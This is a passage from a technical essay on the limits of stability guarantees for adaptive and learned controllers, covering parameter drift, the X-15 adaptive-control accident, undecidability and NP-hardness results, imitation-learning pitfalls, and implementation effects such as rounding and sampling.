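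The running example shows how this calm period can mislead. Suppose the sensor reads 0.1 too high, and an adaptive rule raises the gain k in u = −ky at the rate y². The size of the measured deviation settles at 0.1/(k − 1), so the loop appears to improve as the gain rises. With an unnoticed delay of 0.076 seconds, the loop becomes unstable at k = 20, about 64 hours after starting from k = 2. A one-hour test would end at k = 5.8, when the loop would still be stable with a delay of up to 0.24 seconds.

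Oscillating signals also cause drift. The adaptation rule multiplies the error by another signal in the loop and accumulates the product. If both signals are sine waves of the same frequency, the product generally has a constant part, so the accumulated total grows without limit. At 16.1 radians per second, the full plant also lags by 180 degrees, so the adaptation reinforces the oscillation instead of opposing it.

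| Reference | Disturbance added to the output | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 s |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability in 20 s |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 72 s |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable within 560 s |
| 0 | 3 | Unstable within 1,120 s |

The stability proofs assumed that engineers know the plant's relative degree, which determines how far its output can lag at high frequency, but engineers rarely know this for a real machine. Filtering the output doesn't solve the problem. A smaller disturbance only slows the drift, and the time to failure grows with the inverse square of the disturbance's size.

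In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström blamed poor data. A constant reference can determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two, so the pair can drift along a line. Recordings under u = −2x without a probe had the same defect, since they fitted every plant on the line a − 2b = −1. Åström proposed making the reference vary slowly and strongly enough to determine both parameters, and stopping adaptation when the reference doesn't do this.

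Later work repaired the proofs by adding assumptions. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, proved a stability criterion for controllers that adapt slowly. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use projection, which keeps the parameters inside a fixed set. Their proof covers linear plants whose states can all be measured. In the running example, capping k at 10 in this way would leave a delay margin of 0.15 seconds, however long the sensor offset lasted. Adaptive controllers can therefore have guarantees, but these require a bound on the fast dynamics and some limit on the adaptation.

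### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller was part of the chain of events that killed Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967, when his X-15 rocket aircraft broke up. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe this as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The X-15's adaptive control system, the MH-96, had to work from dense air up to altitudes where the control surfaces had almost no effect. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate, then kept the oscillation below a preset size. It therefore needed no air data and little prior knowledge of the aerodynamics, but by design the loop ran with almost no gain margin.

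Anything that hid or imitated the oscillation could make the system set the gain wrongly. Electrical noise and turbulence made it lower the gain too far. Slack in the control linkage delayed the gain reduction needed during re-entry, as the control surfaces regained their effect. Large pilot commands could saturate the electronics, which masked the oscillation and let the gain climb past the stability limit. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch was using all the available control.

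Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the last flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Starting a minute after launch, arcing from an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The pilot reported two malfunction lights and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. Ground control acknowledged the reports but kept assuring him that the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted in yaw, and the pilot appears to have misread an attitude display that had two modes. Just under four minutes after launch, he reported a spin.

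The aircraft came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up after another 17 seconds.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing set off the accident, and they trace it to management's failure to require environmental tests of the experimental equipment. They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain among the contributing factors, along with the display, the lack of a backup source of flight data and pilot errors. They also conclude that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first clear signs of malfunction. The final oscillation would probably not have happened if the pilot had disengaged the adaptive system when he switched to manual control.

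The two accounts of the break-up differ slightly. Barshi and colleagues attribute it to loads from the oscillating surfaces. NASA emphasises that saturation removed damping and control, so the aircraft's motions continued until the forces broke it up. In both accounts, the adaptive system helped turn a dive into a break-up but did not start the emergency.

The MH-96 had flown on 64 earlier flights. Even if those were independent trials under the same conditions, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 5 percent. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a detailed simulation and used modern theory to design an adaptive controller that they call provably correct. The accident therefore doesn't rule out safe adaptive control. But proving the control law correct would not have kept the untested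 motor off the aircraft, and the proof would have applied after the spin only if it covered saturated control surfaces shared by two axes.

### Questions that no algorithm can settle

A complete automatic test for stability would remove much of the need for staged evidence, but for some simple systems no such test can exist. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, studied systems of the form

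next x = sat(Ax)

where x is a list of numbers, A is a matrix of rational numbers and sat applies to each entry separately. This is a small recurrent network without inputs. Blondel and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary A and always determine correctly whether every starting state converges to zero.

The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The network stores the two halves of the tape as the digits of two numbers, and saturated linear steps shift and change the digits as the machine would. Another unit stays at 1 or −1 while the computation runs and drops to zero when it halts. The network therefore converges to zero from every starting state exactly when the machine halts from every configuration. Philip Hooper had already proved that no algorithm can decide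 this for all machines.

The problem remains even for a bounded region. After one step every state lies between −1 and 1, so convergence from that box is equivalent to convergence from everywhere.

The theorem leaves plenty of room for proofs about particular networks. Stability close to zero depends only on the eigenvalues of A, which engineers can check, and for symmetric A the whole question is decidable. Every stable system also has a finite proof. If A passes the eigenvalue test, a program can calculate which states remain possible after one step, two steps and so on. If at some step they all lie strictly between −1 and 1, the system no longer saturates and must converge. For example, take

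next x₁ = sat(0.5x₁ + 2x₂), next x₂ = sat(0.5x₂)

The largest possible x₁ stays at 1 for three steps and is 0.75 after the fourth, which proves that the system converges.

But engineers have no formula for calculating in advance how many steps they may have to wait. If the program is still running after a week, the network may be unstable, or it may be stable but have a long proof. Some unstable networks have no repeating path that a search could find. Undecidability therefore rules out a test that always answers correctly, but a particular stable controller can still have a certificate. A team that designs its own network can choose one that is easy to verify and reject any candidate for which the verifier returns "unknown".

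### Exact margins and the cost of data

Some questions can be answered by an algorithm, but it may take far too long. When several physical parameters are uncertain, the exact stability margin is the smallest joint change in them that destabilises the loop. Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in 1994 that computing this margin is NP-hard, which means that the computing time of every known algorithm grows explosively in the worst cases. Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a limit somewhere in a box of inputs is also NP-hard.

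Checking the extreme values of each parameter can miss the failure. Consider a loop with one uncertain parameter p between 0 and 1:

dx/dt = −0.4x + py, dy/dt = (1 − p)x − 0.4y

The loop's growth rates are −0.4 ± √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0 and p = 1, both are −0.4, so the loop is stable. At p = 0.5, one is +0.1, so the loop diverges.

Engineers seldom need the exact margin, because a lower bound is enough for a guarantee and convex optimisation can find one quickly. A search for a destabilising plant gives an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds limits how conservative the guarantee can be, and the guarantee is valid even if the gap is wide. The hardness of computing the exact margin therefore affects how much computation a guarantee takes and how precise it is, but does not rule it out.

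The amount of data needed can also be large. Suppose engineers don't know the sign of b. No controller u = −kx can stabilise the running example for both b = 0.1 and b = −0.1, so they have to determine the sign first. With the probe and noise of the earlier identification experiment, getting it right 95 percent of the time takes about 1,700 samples, if something else keeps x in range meanwhile. For b = ±0.01, it takes about 170,000, because the number of samples is proportional to 1/b².

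This can get much worse in systems with many states. If the input reaches an unstable state through a chain of weak links that each reduce its effect tenfold, every additional link multiplies the number of samples required by about 100. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues proved in 2022 that for some classes of linear systems with fewer inputs than states, the amount of data any learning method needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

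These are worst cases, and engineers can often change the problem. A stronger probe, another actuator or knowledge of which way a motor turns could remove most of the difficulty. Engineers also rarely start with no information, because knowing that the existing controller works rules out many possible plants.

### When an accurate imitation diverges

A team can train a controller by imitation, fitting a network to recordings of an expert. A close match between the network and the expert on new recordings may be weak evidence of how the controller will behave in closed loop.

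Suppose the plant dx/dt = −x + u is controlled by an expert that always outputs zero, which leaves it stable. If the recordings contain only deviations below 0.001, a network that has learned u = 1.5x has an error of at most 0.0015 on them, which could pass for noise. In the closed loop, however, the network gives dx/dt = 0.5x, so a deviation of 0.001 grows in ten seconds to about 0.15, a state the expert never visited.

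A better fitting method might correct this network, but *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a limit on every method that learns only from an expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning. A smooth, deterministic imitator's error in operation can exceed its error on that data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even when the expert is also smooth and deterministic and the effects of disturbances die out exponentially.

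Imitators can fall outside the theorem if they are not smooth, use more than the current state, or add randomness that depends strongly on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues report experiments in which such policies helped, and use the theorem to explain the success of two methods popular in robotics: diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise, and action chunking, which commits to several actions at a time. The theorem also doesn't apply if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough. One way to spread the recordings is to add a probing signal to the expert's commands.

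The result rules out a general guarantee based on imitation error alone for simple imitators and narrow data. Engineers who have identified the plant can still prove that a particular imitator is stable, because they use information beyond the expert's recordings. An imitator submitted under aviation's draft guideline on machine learning would therefore need closed-loop evidence as well as a good test score.

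### From the certificate to the device

A correct proof may not apply to the controller that runs on the machine. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors can change the output of image classifiers that had been verified as safe.

In the running example, suppose an 8-bit output covers −1 to 1 in steps of about 0.008. When |x| is below 0.002, the command 2x rounds to zero and the deviation grows. The loop stays within about 0.004 of the equilibrium but never settles at it. A proof can cover this by treating the rounding error as a small disturbance.

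Rounding in a recurrent controller's memory can do more harm. Suppose the memory h averages measurements x over 100 seconds and the computer updates it every 0.01 seconds. Each update adds (x − h)/10,000 to h. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers near 0.6 are about 0.0005 apart, so the computer rounds away any update smaller than half of that. At h = 0.6, the memory would not change unless x differed from it by more than 2.4, so the controller would no longer do the averaging that the engineers analysed.

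Sampling also changes the loop. If a computer measures x at regular intervals and holds its command in between, u = −2x stabilises the nominal plant for intervals up to 1.1 seconds, and u = −20x for intervals up to 0.10 seconds. With Euler's method, which some verifiers use to advance the plant, the calculated limit for u = −2x is 2 seconds, so a proof based on Euler steps of 1.5 seconds would certify a loop that diverges. The difference is small at short intervals, but engineers must still include it in the uncertainty set, along with computing delays and irregular timing.

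Sensor errors can affect both the controller and its monitor. If a sensor reads 0.1 too high, u = −2x moves the real deviation to −0.2 while the sensor shows −0.1. A low reading can also delay an alarm. In the earlier fallback example, the worst plant was recoverable only if the alarm came before |x| reached 0.465. If the sensor reads 0.1 too low, an alarm set at that limit would come at 0.565. Engineers can subtract a known error bound from the threshold, but a frozen or disconnected sensor has no useful bound, so the monitor needs a separate sensor or some other way to detect the fault.

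A certificate for a neural policy applies to particular weights, so retraining can void it even if the policy's score improves. The old evidence still covers some small changes. Suppose a and b lie between 0.95 and 1.05, and retraining changes the command 2x inside u = −sat(2x) by at most 0.89|x| at every state. The retrained policy still pushes hard enough to return x to zero from anywhere in the certified region |x| < 0.905. This argument works because the policy has no memory and the plant has one state. With a recurrent controller, engineers would usually have to run the verifier again. They also have to verify the weights that the device will load, since compressing a network or converting it to lower precision changes it after training.
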